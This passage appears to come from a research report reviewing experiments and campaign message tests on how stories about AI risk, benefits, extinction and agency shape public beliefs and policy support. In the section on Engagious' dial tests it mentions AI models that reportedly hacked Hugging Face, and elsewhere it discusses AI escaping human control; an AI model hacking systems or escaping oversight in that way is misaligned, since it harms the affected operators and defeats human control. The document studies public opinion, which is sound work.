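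These figures are less certain because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They could not apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. Removing impatient people from only some of the groups left the groups less comparable than random assignment had made them.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar difference between beliefs and policy opinions on the narrower subject of AI and energy. They gave 2,142 Americans either no text, a text about how AI could save energy in buildings, or a text about how much electricity AI uses. The last text included an estimate that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. The table shows the effects in both experiments as percentages of each scale's full length, to make them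 roughly comparable.

| Experiment | Story | Expected impact of AI | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science Communication* (2025) | Risks to daily life | 13% more negative | 4% higher |
| *Science Communication* (2025) | Benefits to daily life | 7% more positive | No clear change |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI's electricity use | 15% more negative (environment) | 3% higher |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Energy savings from AI | 10% more positive (environment) | 2% lower, not significant |

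In both experiments, the negative story changed beliefs roughly four or five times as much as it changed support for regulation. One reason is probably that opinions about regulation also depend on other things, such as trust in government. Another is that many people already wanted regulation. In the energy experiment, the control group's average support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies was 42 on a scale from −100 to 100.

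The exception was a subsidy for AI-run heating and cooling. The energy-saving text raised support for it by 15 points on the same scale, not far short of the 21-point rise in optimism about AI and the environment. That text was about energy use in buildings, so the subsidy was an obvious next step. The electricity text was about AI in general, and it lowered support for the subsidy by only 6 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this mismatch between text and policy explains part of the difference. If so, a story affects support for a policy most when the policy closely matches the story's problem or promise, which is how the fourth link in the chain from story to policy should work.

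The regulation result is less secure than the others. Brodeur and his co-authors used one-sided tests, which are easier to pass, because they had predicted the direction of each effect. In a two-sided test, the electricity text's effect on regulation would have fallen just outside the usual threshold for significance. Although that text concerned only energy, it also made people more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity, so a story about one present harm can lower opinions of AI more broadly.

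### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint of Buolamwini and other critics, which they call the distraction hypothesis, on readers. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered each experiment, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

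Participants in three groups read five headlines with their opening lines, about existential threats, present harms or benefits depending on the group, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not style.

People then rated various outcomes in three ways. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be able to cause it, "likelihood" meant the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. The p-values in brackets are corrected for the large number of hypotheses, and values below 0.05 usually count as statistically significant.

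| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
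| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. Most ratings of present harms also rose slightly, and in Study 1 the rise was significant. Under the distraction hypothesis, they should have fallen. People in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

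In Study 2, however, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was clearly significant before the correction but narrowly missed the threshold after it. Study 3, which had more participants, did not replicate it. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, so the studies may have differed because responses vary between the two countries, or the Study 2 result may have been chance.

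The paper's title is a little stronger than these figures justify, because failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. Calculated from the p-value that Hoes and Gilardi report, the 95% range for the effect on impact in Study 3 is about −0.2 to +0.4. A loss as large as 0.42 therefore looks unlikely among the Americans in that study, but a small loss is possible.

The experiments also test only one version of the critics' complaint. The critics were concerned about money and legislators' time, which are limited, but a participant can rate both extinction and biased software nine out of ten. The first two studies also asked people to rank the risks, which is closer to the choice legislators face, and included questions about a petition for responsible AI development. Study 2 measured support for AI policies as well. But Hoes and Gilardi based their published test on the ratings.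 Their results are good evidence that extinction stories do not make ordinary readers stop worrying about bias or misinformation.

### Three versions of a politician's speech

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) is more directly about policy. In October and November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a short speech about automation and AI by an invented politician, and a control group of 3,304 read nothing.

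In the optimistic speech, a short progress narrative, the politician forecast higher productivity and new jobs and promised that "misplaced fears" would not stop the advance of technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted that jobs would disappear, wages would fall and "tech tycoons" would take most of the benefits, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined both forecasts and both promises, and none of the three speeches mentioned extinction.

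In the control group, 64% said that politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic speech raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, to about 71%, and the balanced speech raised it by 4.0 points. The optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6 points, to about 61%. Its effect would have had to be more than five times as large to bring support below half.

The effect of optimism is also the less reliable of the two. It was significant only when the researchers adjusted for participants' age, job and other characteristics. It came mostly from the United States, where it was −5.7 points, while in Italy it was almost zero. The pessimistic speech added 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but none of the three speeches had a clear effect on this question in Germany. Battiston and colleagues describe the three countries as similar, which seems to oversimplify these results.

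The speeches changed people's reasons more than their conclusions. When participants had to give arguments for or against intervention, the pessimistic speech increased mentions of job losses by 12.1 points, nearly twice its effect on support for intervention. The optimistic speech increased pro-market arguments by 8.3 points, about three times its effect on support. Many people evidently adopted the speaker's arguments but gave the same answer they would have given anyway. This supports the weaker view of narratives, that they mostly affect how people justify a policy.

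However, "intervention" is vague and could include the optimistic politician's plan to promote AI, so the questions about specific policies are more informative. Participants could choose any number of policies from a list of nine, which the researchers sorted into five groups. The table shows the change in percentage points among the 10,877 people who passed an attention check.

| Policy | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
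|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on firms that use robots | −1.6 (not significant) | +0.5 (not significant) | +2.4 |
| Stronger rules for AI and social media, or breaking up big tech firms | +2.4 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Redistribution, such as a universal income or a minimum wage | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| Education and training | +5.7 | +5.1 | +3.3 |
| Tax credits for innovation | +3.8 | +3.9 | +0.4 (not significant) |

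Support for the robot tax and the tax credits changed roughly as one would expect from the stories, but support for redistribution rose by the same amount whether people had just read that AI would create jobs or destroy them. Perhaps spending a few minutes thinking about AI and work makes people support more policies. If so, part of a story's apparent effect comes from raising the subject, and only a comparison between two stories can remove that part.

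The list also had no option to pause or slow down AI. The survey therefore can't show whether the progress narrative makes a pause look absurd, which is the main effect one would expect from a close reading of Andreessen.

### Saying yes and signing

Battiston and his co-authors also offered three real petitions on Change.org, one matching each speech. About 43% of participants said they would sign one, but about 3%, or 320 people, did so after receiving a link at the end of the survey. Of these, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

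The optimistic speech reduced willingness to sign any petition by 3.0 points, and the balanced speech reduced it by 3.5. The pessimistic speech had no significant effect. A story can therefore make more people want the government to act without making more of them willing to sign a petition. The researchers could not match signatures to speeches, so they measured these effects only on stated willingness to sign, which poorly predicted actual signing.

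From these results, the researchers argue that talking about AI reduces both political mobilisation and polarisation, and that this helps to explain why politicians had said so little about it. They measure polarisation as:

polarisation = 4 × share choosing the optimistic side × share choosing the pessimistic side

The index is highest, at 1, when people split evenly between the two extremes. Among those who signed on Change.org it was about 0.17 (4 × 0.12 × 0.36), roughly half its value for the beliefs people had expressed earlier. But the index falls when one side shrinks as well as when people move to the middle. Three times as many signers chose the pessimistic petition as the optimistic one, so a party that promised to protect workers might see an opportunity in these figures. The pessimistic speech did not reduce polarisation on this measure, so the argument applies only to the other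 two speeches.

### A regulator or a pause

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment in which Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, asked 1,200 Americans directly about slowing AI down. Participants read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, or none. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article also described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

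The fear article raised estimates of existential risk the most. After reading it, 9% of people called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt more fear while reading were more likely to support a pause, and those who felt more hope were less likely to.

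Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a narrative changes which proposal people prefer. The fear article resembles the apocalypse narrative, and the hope article, in which people are learning to manage the danger, is closer to the control narrative. A reader who thinks regulation can work has less reason to want a pause, and Johanna found that the belief that regulation is effective partly explained the hope article's results.

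She asks readers to treat the findings with caution, because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each emotion, so the articles may have differed in other ways that mattered. She assigned the articles at random, but could not randomise how afraid each reader felt. People who already favoured a pause may have found the same article more frightening.

### One reading, few rivals

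Almost all of these researchers measured opinions minutes after a single reading. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in desire for intervention or support for any specific policy. A follow-up of that size could have missed a small remaining effect, and the American election had taken place in the meantime. Even so, the follow-up provides no evidence that one speech can change policy preferences permanently.

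These experiments can also understate a narrative's effect, because the control groups had heard the stories before. In a separate panel survey, Brewer, who also worked on the Pandora experiment, found that people brought up both social progress and Pandora's box unprompted, and that those who followed technology news were more likely to do so. Since researchers cannot recruit a control group that has never heard these stories, an experiment measures only the effect of hearing one again. If years of films and headlines have already formed people's views, one more article will do little to change them.

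Outside experiments, people also hear counterarguments. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal set of polls with about 570 Americans, shows how much these can matter. In the first round, each argument for extinction risk came with counterarguments, and of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk and seven raised it. In the largest round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. However, people were not randomly assigned to see the counterarguments, since these were different rounds. As a check, AI Impacts presented an irrelevant argument about AI and music as though it were a reason to fear extinction, and people found it more compelling than most of the real arguments. Small changes in such estimates may therefore be mostly noise.

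Battiston's balanced speech is a better test of mixed messages because readers were assigned to it at random. If its hopeful and worrying halves had counted equally, it would have raised support for intervention by about 2 points, midway between the effects of the other two speeches. It raised support by 4 points, closer to the effect of the pessimistic speech. The *Science Communication* experiment found a similar imbalance, with the risk article moving opinions about twice as far as the benefit article. Bad news about AI may be more persuasive than good news, but that does not make extinction the best campaign message, and it ranked last among the themes tested in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025).

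Researchers are starting to use richer material and to record what people do. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) registers an experiment, planned for June 2026, that uses videos. Its outcomes include support for AI regulation and whether people opt in to training. But most existing experiments cover only one of the four measures of policy plausibility, which is support, and several cover little more than beliefs. Participants could favour both a regulator and a pause, or both a robot tax and tax credits for the firms that might have to pay it. They never had to give up one proposal to get another, although legislators make that trade-off when they decide what to take seriously.

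## Message tests run by campaigners and communication researchers

Several groups ran tests in 2025 and 2026 to find out which stories about AI campaigners should tell, whereas academics compare such stories to learn how opinions form. Most of the groups already wanted stricter rules for AI, and their aims affected which messages they wrote and what they measured.

### Eighteen messages, ranked

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors looked for messages that would lead Americans to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want public pressure to produce laws that reduce AI risk, including the risk of extinction, but think talking about extinction will not create that pressure.

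An October 2025 survey of 1,063 people tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. It used maximum difference scaling, which makes people choose between messages, but here not between policies.

1. A person sees four of the 18 messages at random and picks the most compelling and the least compelling.
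2. The person answers 15 such questions. That makes 60 places for 18 messages, so each message appears about 3.3 times per person, or roughly 3,500 times in the whole survey.
3. Each answer settles five of the six possible comparisons among the four messages. If someone picks A as the most compelling and D as the least, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. Only B against C remains open.
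4. In the simplest form of scoring, the researcher subtracts a message's "least" choices from its "most" choices and divides by the number of times it appeared.

Suppose people saw a message 3,500 times and picked it as most compelling 1,100 times and least compelling 750 times. Its score would be (1,100 − 750) ÷ 3,500, or +0.10. People pick one "most" and one "least" in every question, so the scores average about zero, and some messages will score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive.

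Messages about jobs and children scored highest, those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Mental health also scored poorly, mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme averaged zero. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence can change the order, and the ranking of the weaker themes is uncertain. Trippenbach and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say existential risk did worst in all demographic groups, because it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

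*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a preregistered, randomised British trial that Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 adults in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, messages about environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Extinction also came last in the American test, but that test had no messages about the environment, so the top-scoring theme depends partly on which themes the researchers include.

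### Why extinction might rank last

Trippenbach and his co-authors offer three psychological explanations. The first is that people reminded of death defend their existing beliefs and reject the message, as terror management theory predicts. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself sounds unrealistic. The third is that people engage more easily with subjects that relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

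The survey tested none of the three explanations. Its report acknowledges that they apply findings from other fields, and some of its own evidence doesn't fit them well. If reminders of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should also have done badly. Google searches about AI and suicide also jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

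Personal relevance is a better explanation, since most parents can imagine a child confiding in a chatbot. But people 65 or older responded most strongly to messages about both jobs and children, and many of them have presumably retired. They may have been thinking of their families. Many participants may also not have believed the extinction messages, and a ranking cannot distinguish disbelief from avoidance.

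### Appeal and effect

A ranking measures how much a message appeals to people compared with other messages. A message's effect on policy support is how much reading it changes that support, compared with not reading it. The most appealing message may not have the largest effect.

In a hypothetical example, 70% of people already want an AI regulator, and a popular message about jobs raises that to 71%. A message about extinction that most people dislike might still raise support for a pause from 20% to 30%, because few people had considered a pause before. The jobs message would rank higher, but the extinction message would change more minds. In Johanna's experiment, the article that covered only catastrophic risks had the strongest effect on support for a pause.

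People are also poor judges of what they will do. In Battiston's experiment, most people who said they would sign a petition never did. Social Change Lab measured what people did by offering its participants a real petition for AI regulation. Over a quarter signed it, but that total doesn't show which harm persuaded them.

The best message also depends on the policy it is meant to support. People persuaded by a message about jobs may want retraining schemes, which would do nothing to stop an AI that escapes human control. Trippenbach and colleagues argue, however, that public anger about a specific harm, such as suicides linked to chatbots, can lead to general rules on safety testing, independent audits and liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

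They admit that such a campaign could achieve nothing beyond age limits for chatbots. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The European Commission's story about AI and work also made workers partly responsible for adapting. A theme can therefore rank first even if many of its supporters see nothing for the government to do.

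*Messages, frames and messengers*, written by someone who works in climate communication, calls for a permanent organisation to test messages about AI safety. It describes the likely benefit as "mandate-building and discourse-shifting, not a lever on legislation".

### Catastrophe as the ending

Trippenbach's messages each stood alone, so the survey could not show whether extinction is more persuasive at the end of a longer argument. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a test of such an argument. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script, which shows researchers where the speaker wins or loses them. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It recommends this order:

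1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July as the example.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or dominate others, or AI itself threatens humanity.
4. Government action, such as federal testing, compulsory incident reports and a kill switch.

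In the first round, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified by it, and Engagious reports that the new script was much more persuasive.

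A warning about extinction may fail at the start of a speech but still work at the end. The results of the two tests are compatible, because Trippenbach and his colleagues ran theirs nine months before the incident, when campaigners had no comparable example to offer. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines do not make readers less worried about present harms, which also suggests that one speech can include both.

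But Engagious did not try the reverse order, so the incident might have worked just as well at the start. Between the rounds, the writers also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, because users of AI did not think it applied to them, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. They also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Participants then brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* themselves. The real incident seems to have made this old story more believable, although Trippenbach and his co-authors worry that such films make an AI takeover seem like fantasy.

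The test provides more evidence about fear than about policy. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including the kill switch, which is also popular in national polls, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The new ending may have increased their worry without being necessary for their support. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific measures. Some conservative men made the race argument that China would not restrain itself, yet most of them supported a binding international agreement.

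Engagious published no scores or sample sizes with its summary and did not name a client. It says it wanted to understand how people react to messages on AI risk, and its main finding was a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". It also reports that an opposing techno-optimist script failed. Participants did not believe that AI would bring longer lives and plentiful food or be an "infinitely patient tutor". But Engagious describes improving only the pro-safety script between rounds, so an improved techno-optimist script might have done better.

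*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, tests that narrative more fairly because it uses Andreessen's own words. The institute, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, asked American voters about his claim that AI is quite possibly the best thing civilisation has created and that developing it is a moral obligation. 32% agreed and 31% disagreed. The progress narrative therefore had some appeal, although voters preferred statements that AI serves a rich and powerful elite.

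### Moving fear into the background

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives advice that campaigners who hold the present-harm account could use to make people think less about extinction. FrameWorks, an American non-profit that studies how advocates should present social issues, wants people to see AI as a matter of power and justice. It treats fear of an AI takeover as a misconception to push into the background. It ran an earlier phase of the project with the MacArthur Foundation and published a toolkit for advocates and organisers in August 2026.

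The FrameWorks Institute published its results in May 2026, but ran its survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, before most people had much experience with chatbots. Across three experiments, 7,867 Americans read one of 32 messages or, in the control groups, nothing, with about 225 people in each group. The table shows the main effects FrameWorks reports.

| Message | Belief | Change from control group |
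|---|---|---|
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | AI is unbiased | About −3% for each |
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | Biased AI causes harm | +3% to +7% |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4% and −6% |
| AI "echoes" society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +2% |
| AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
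| AI "amplifies" society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4% |

These effects are small, and some only show that people had read the text. Participants who had just read that biased AI causes harm were slightly more likely to agree that it does. With 32 messages and five sets of questions, FrameWorks also made at least 160 comparisons, and about eight of those would pass the usual test for significance by chance alone. Its methods supplement describes no correction for this.

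FrameWorks asked about policies, including a right to sue AI companies, a federal regulator, and a halt to AI development by existing companies until they pass an independent ethical assessment. But the effects it published in support of its advice all concern beliefs about bias and human involvement, so they are not evidence that "echo" or "amplify" makes anyone more willing to regulate AI.

FrameWorks also recommends telling people that AI looks for patterns in data and isn't "aware or conscious like humans are". In interviews and focus groups, people who had expected AI to take over seemed reassured by this. But the message doesn't address MIRI's argument, which does not require a conscious machine. A chess program can beat a person without being aware of anything. FrameWorks warns that the message may also lead people to conclude that a machine without feelings must be objective.

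FrameWorks also found that many Americans already saw AI as an objective tool, and so blamed harm on whoever misused it instead of on the company that made it. FrameWorks thinks this leads them to underestimate the need for regulation. Calling AI a tool may not make people hold its makers responsible unless the speaker also explains what the makers decide.

### An hour on extinction

The Harvard book talk allowed far more time to discuss extinction than a one-sentence message or a dial test could. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is by the speaker, Nate Soares of MIRI, and Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who questioned him on stage. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on 11 March, then Kestin raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Soares had an interest in the result because he and MIRI want governments to halt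 the development of superintelligence.

About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced.

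People who knew a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 raised them and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This could mean the argument is most persuasive to people who have not heard the counterarguments, but the groups were tiny and there was no comparison group.

Noah Wilson, a campaigner, ran a pilot study with a similar weakness. After people read a three-minute article on superintelligence, 56% became moderately or much more supportive of federal AI regulation. This effect is far larger than those in the randomised experiments, which suggests that much of it came from the study's design.

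At Harvard, 93% of respondents already agreed before the talk that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, so there was hardly any room for an increase. Agreement rose to 96% afterward. The survey had no question about support for a halt.

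## Randomised experiments that call AI a tool, an agent or a race

People who call AI a tool usually want its makers and users to be held responsible for the damage it does. They tend to assume that audiences will blame people if AI is described as a tool and the machine if it is described as an agent. Experimenters can test this by changing a few words in a story about an accident, but few have also asked readers which laws they would want.

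### Dr. AI's dangerous advice

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave students a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people ended up in hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while in the instrument version the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. Both versions ended with the families preparing to sue Health A.I., the company behind the model.

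Readers then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, on separate scales from 1 to 100. Petersen and Almor recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and analysed the answers of the 122 who finished and could recall the story.

The wording made almost no difference to the average scores. The AI scored 50 in the agent version and 49 in the instrument version, and the patients scored 43 and 42. The company scored 72 and 69, a small difference in the opposite direction from Petersen and Almor's prediction. They note that averages are a poor guide here because the answers clustered at points such as 0, 50 and 100, so they used a statistical model for ranked answers that also accounted for readers' self-reported experience with AI.

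In that model, readers with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version than in the instrument version (p = 0.032), but readers with more experience did not. Petersen and Almor suggest that people who don't know how a system works fall back on thinking of it as a person. They cite two earlier studies of factory robots that fit this account. Factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike when they read "Paul waits patiently" than when they read "UR-5 is switched to idle mode", but technology students did not. However, the two studies used somewhat different methods.

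The ratings were more strongly related to readers' experience than to the wording. The least experienced quarter of readers rated the AI 60 on average, and the most experienced quarter rated it 34. Even the most experienced quarter were hardly experts, since the average reader rated their own experience at 20 out of 100 and the most common answer was zero.

Petersen and Almor also conclude that readers at every level of experience blamed the company less in the agent version, and that the effect was stronger among the more experienced. This would be their most important result for policy, because a law can make a company pay but can't punish a program, but it is also their least secure. The averages show the opposite, and the model's estimates for the wording and for its interaction with experience have opposite signs. That normally means an effect shrinks or reverses as experience rises,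 but Petersen and Almor describe one that grows. The two stories also differ in more than grammar. Only the agent version contains the word "error", and the instrument version introduces the company first, as the creator of Dr. A.I.

### A tool that shares the responsibility

A person can call AI a tool without treating it like one. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people to read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that gave warnings, either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The researchers varied whether the assistant was on and whether the car crashed. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 to 100.

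After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points lower and the assistant 47 points higher if the assistant had been on rather than off. When the driver avoided a crash, having the assistant on lowered the driver's rating by 43 points and raised the assistant's by 137, so the two received about equal credit. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Yet in every version, participants strongly agreed that the assistant was a tool.

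In a follow-up study, 194 people read about the same crash, but with an ordinary warning device in place of the AI. Switching the device on had no significant effect on either rating. Longin and colleagues conclude that even the most basic AI assistant takes on a share of responsibility that other tools do not. But they compared two separate studies, so participants were not randomly assigned to read about the AI or the ordinary device.

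The word "responsibility" also overstates how participants judged the AI assistant after a crash. With the assistant off, its rating was 143 points below the driver's. The driver's rating could not exceed 100, so the assistant's was −43 at most. Turning it on added 47 points, which brings its rating to 4 at most. On average, then, participants did not clearly agree that the AI was responsible for the crash, though they rejected the idea less firmly than when it was off. They gave the AI credit much more readily than blame, which would suit a manufacturer because the driver would take most of the blame when the product failed.

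These results also make it less likely that calling AI a "tool" would by itself shift blame back to people. Participants already thought of the assistant as a tool, yet they held the driver less responsible when the assistant was on.

### Precise machines and warm ones

Mechanical language can also make people trust AI more. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, ran two experiments in Germany in August 2025. In the first, 862 people read a news article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed the benefits, and the other stressed uncertainty, harm and who would be accountable. The researchers also varied whether the article described the chatbot in human-like terms such as warmth, machine-like terms such as precision, or neither.

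The table shows differences in trust in the AI, on a seven-point scale, relative to people who read the risk article with neither description. Each figure is the sum of the effects in the researchers' model for a reader with average AI competence, a measure that combines attitudes, knowledge and use.

| Description of the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 (baseline) | +0.43 |
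| Human-like | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Machine-like | +0.48 | +0.43 |

A few words describing the chatbot as "precise" raised trust about as much as the whole progress article did. They also removed the difference in trust between readers who had just learned about the risks and readers who had learned about the benefits. This result is consistent with FrameWorks' warning that people may assume a machine without feelings must be objective. A critic who calls AI "just a machine" to make it less impressive could make it sound more reliable.

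In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that emphasised either progress or risk, then chatted with a bot about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to "Kai", which had a human face and a warm style, and others to "InfoBot", which had a chip icon and a terse style. People felt closer to Kai but did not trust it more. The article had no direct effect on trust either, but an article about labour shortages was unlikely to change what people thought of a chatbot explaining brain implants.

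Answer quality is a concern in both experiments. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. That would have removed about three quarters of the participants, so they relaxed the rule before analysing the data. If many participants answered carelessly, the real effects could be larger than the measured ones.

Neither experiment included questions about policy, and it isn't obvious what the answers would have been. Someone who trusts a chatbot may see less need for rules, or may trust it because they assume rules already exist.

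### Autonomy, feelings and support for bans

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports the only experiments here on how to describe AI that measured policy views. Across four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about an invented assistant called Corion. The autonomous version could turn itself on and had dropped its calculations to read about wind and heat, while the opposite version stayed off until someone needed it. Some participants also, or instead, read about whether Corion was sentient (able to sense and feel). The sentient version felt "intense pleasure" at a cool breeze.

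Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. After that they answered questions about AI in general, including how harmful it might be and whether they supported bans on some kinds of advanced AI.

| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of autonomy on support for bans | Effect of sentience on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on support for bans |
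|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Higher | No clear change | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Not tested | Higher | Higher |
| 3 | 741 | Higher | No clear change | No clear change | Lower |
| 4 | 1,451 | Higher | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Describing AI as sentient raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in the next and had no clear effect in the largest. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that reactions may have changed because ChatGPT was released between experiments, or because the third experiment labelled autonomy and sentience separately. A simpler explanation is that the description has no stable effect.

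The results for autonomy are more consistent. Describing AI as autonomous made it seem more harmful in all three experiments that tested this, but never clearly changed support for bans. In every experiment, people who saw more harm in AI were also more likely to want bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. From these correlations alone, one might have predicted that a more frightening description would increase support for bans.

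That prediction may still be right, because the experiments were too small to rule it out. In the fourth experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Even if the whole correlation between perceived harm and support for bans were causal, support would have risen by about 0.06 standard deviations, too little to detect reliably with 1,451 people. The questions also matched the story poorly. One was about banning AI-enhanced humans and another about banning sentient AI, but none was about an off switch, which would have been closer to a story about a machine that turns itself on. Brodeur and colleagues found the largest policy effect when the text and the policy were about the same thing.

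### An arms race in 2018

The race argument is easier to test because its supporters draw a policy directly from it. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe describe an experiment with 2,000 Americans in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Center for the Governance of AI, 2019). All of the participants read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more, and three other groups each read one further passage.

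- In the nationalist passage, military and technology leaders called for more spending to stay ahead. A leaked government memo compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
- In the war-risk passage, experts feared that the two countries would rush to deploy systems they did not understand, with catastrophic accidents as a result. Elon Musk warned that the competition was the most likely cause of a third world war.
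- The common-humanity passage repeated the same fears word for word, but replaced Musk with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He called AI potentially the worst event in the history of civilisation, but added that people could use it for good if they managed it properly.

Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this might make the arms race worse. They also said whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant losing some American advantages. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the answers for each group. The average scores in the table are on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement with military investment) to 2 (strong agreement).

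| Further passage | Agreed with military investment | Disagreed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 0.61 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 0.54 |
| War risk (Musk) | 46% | 20% | 0.45 |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 50% | 13% | 0.60 |

Zhang and Dafoe report that the war-risk passage reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%" and that no other passage had a clear effect on either statement. The 27% is a relative change in the average score. The share who agreed fell by only about three percentage points. According to the methods section of the full report by the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), the researchers gave everyone who answered "I don't know" the overall average. Calculated that way, the score falls from 0.614 to 0.446, a drop of 27%.

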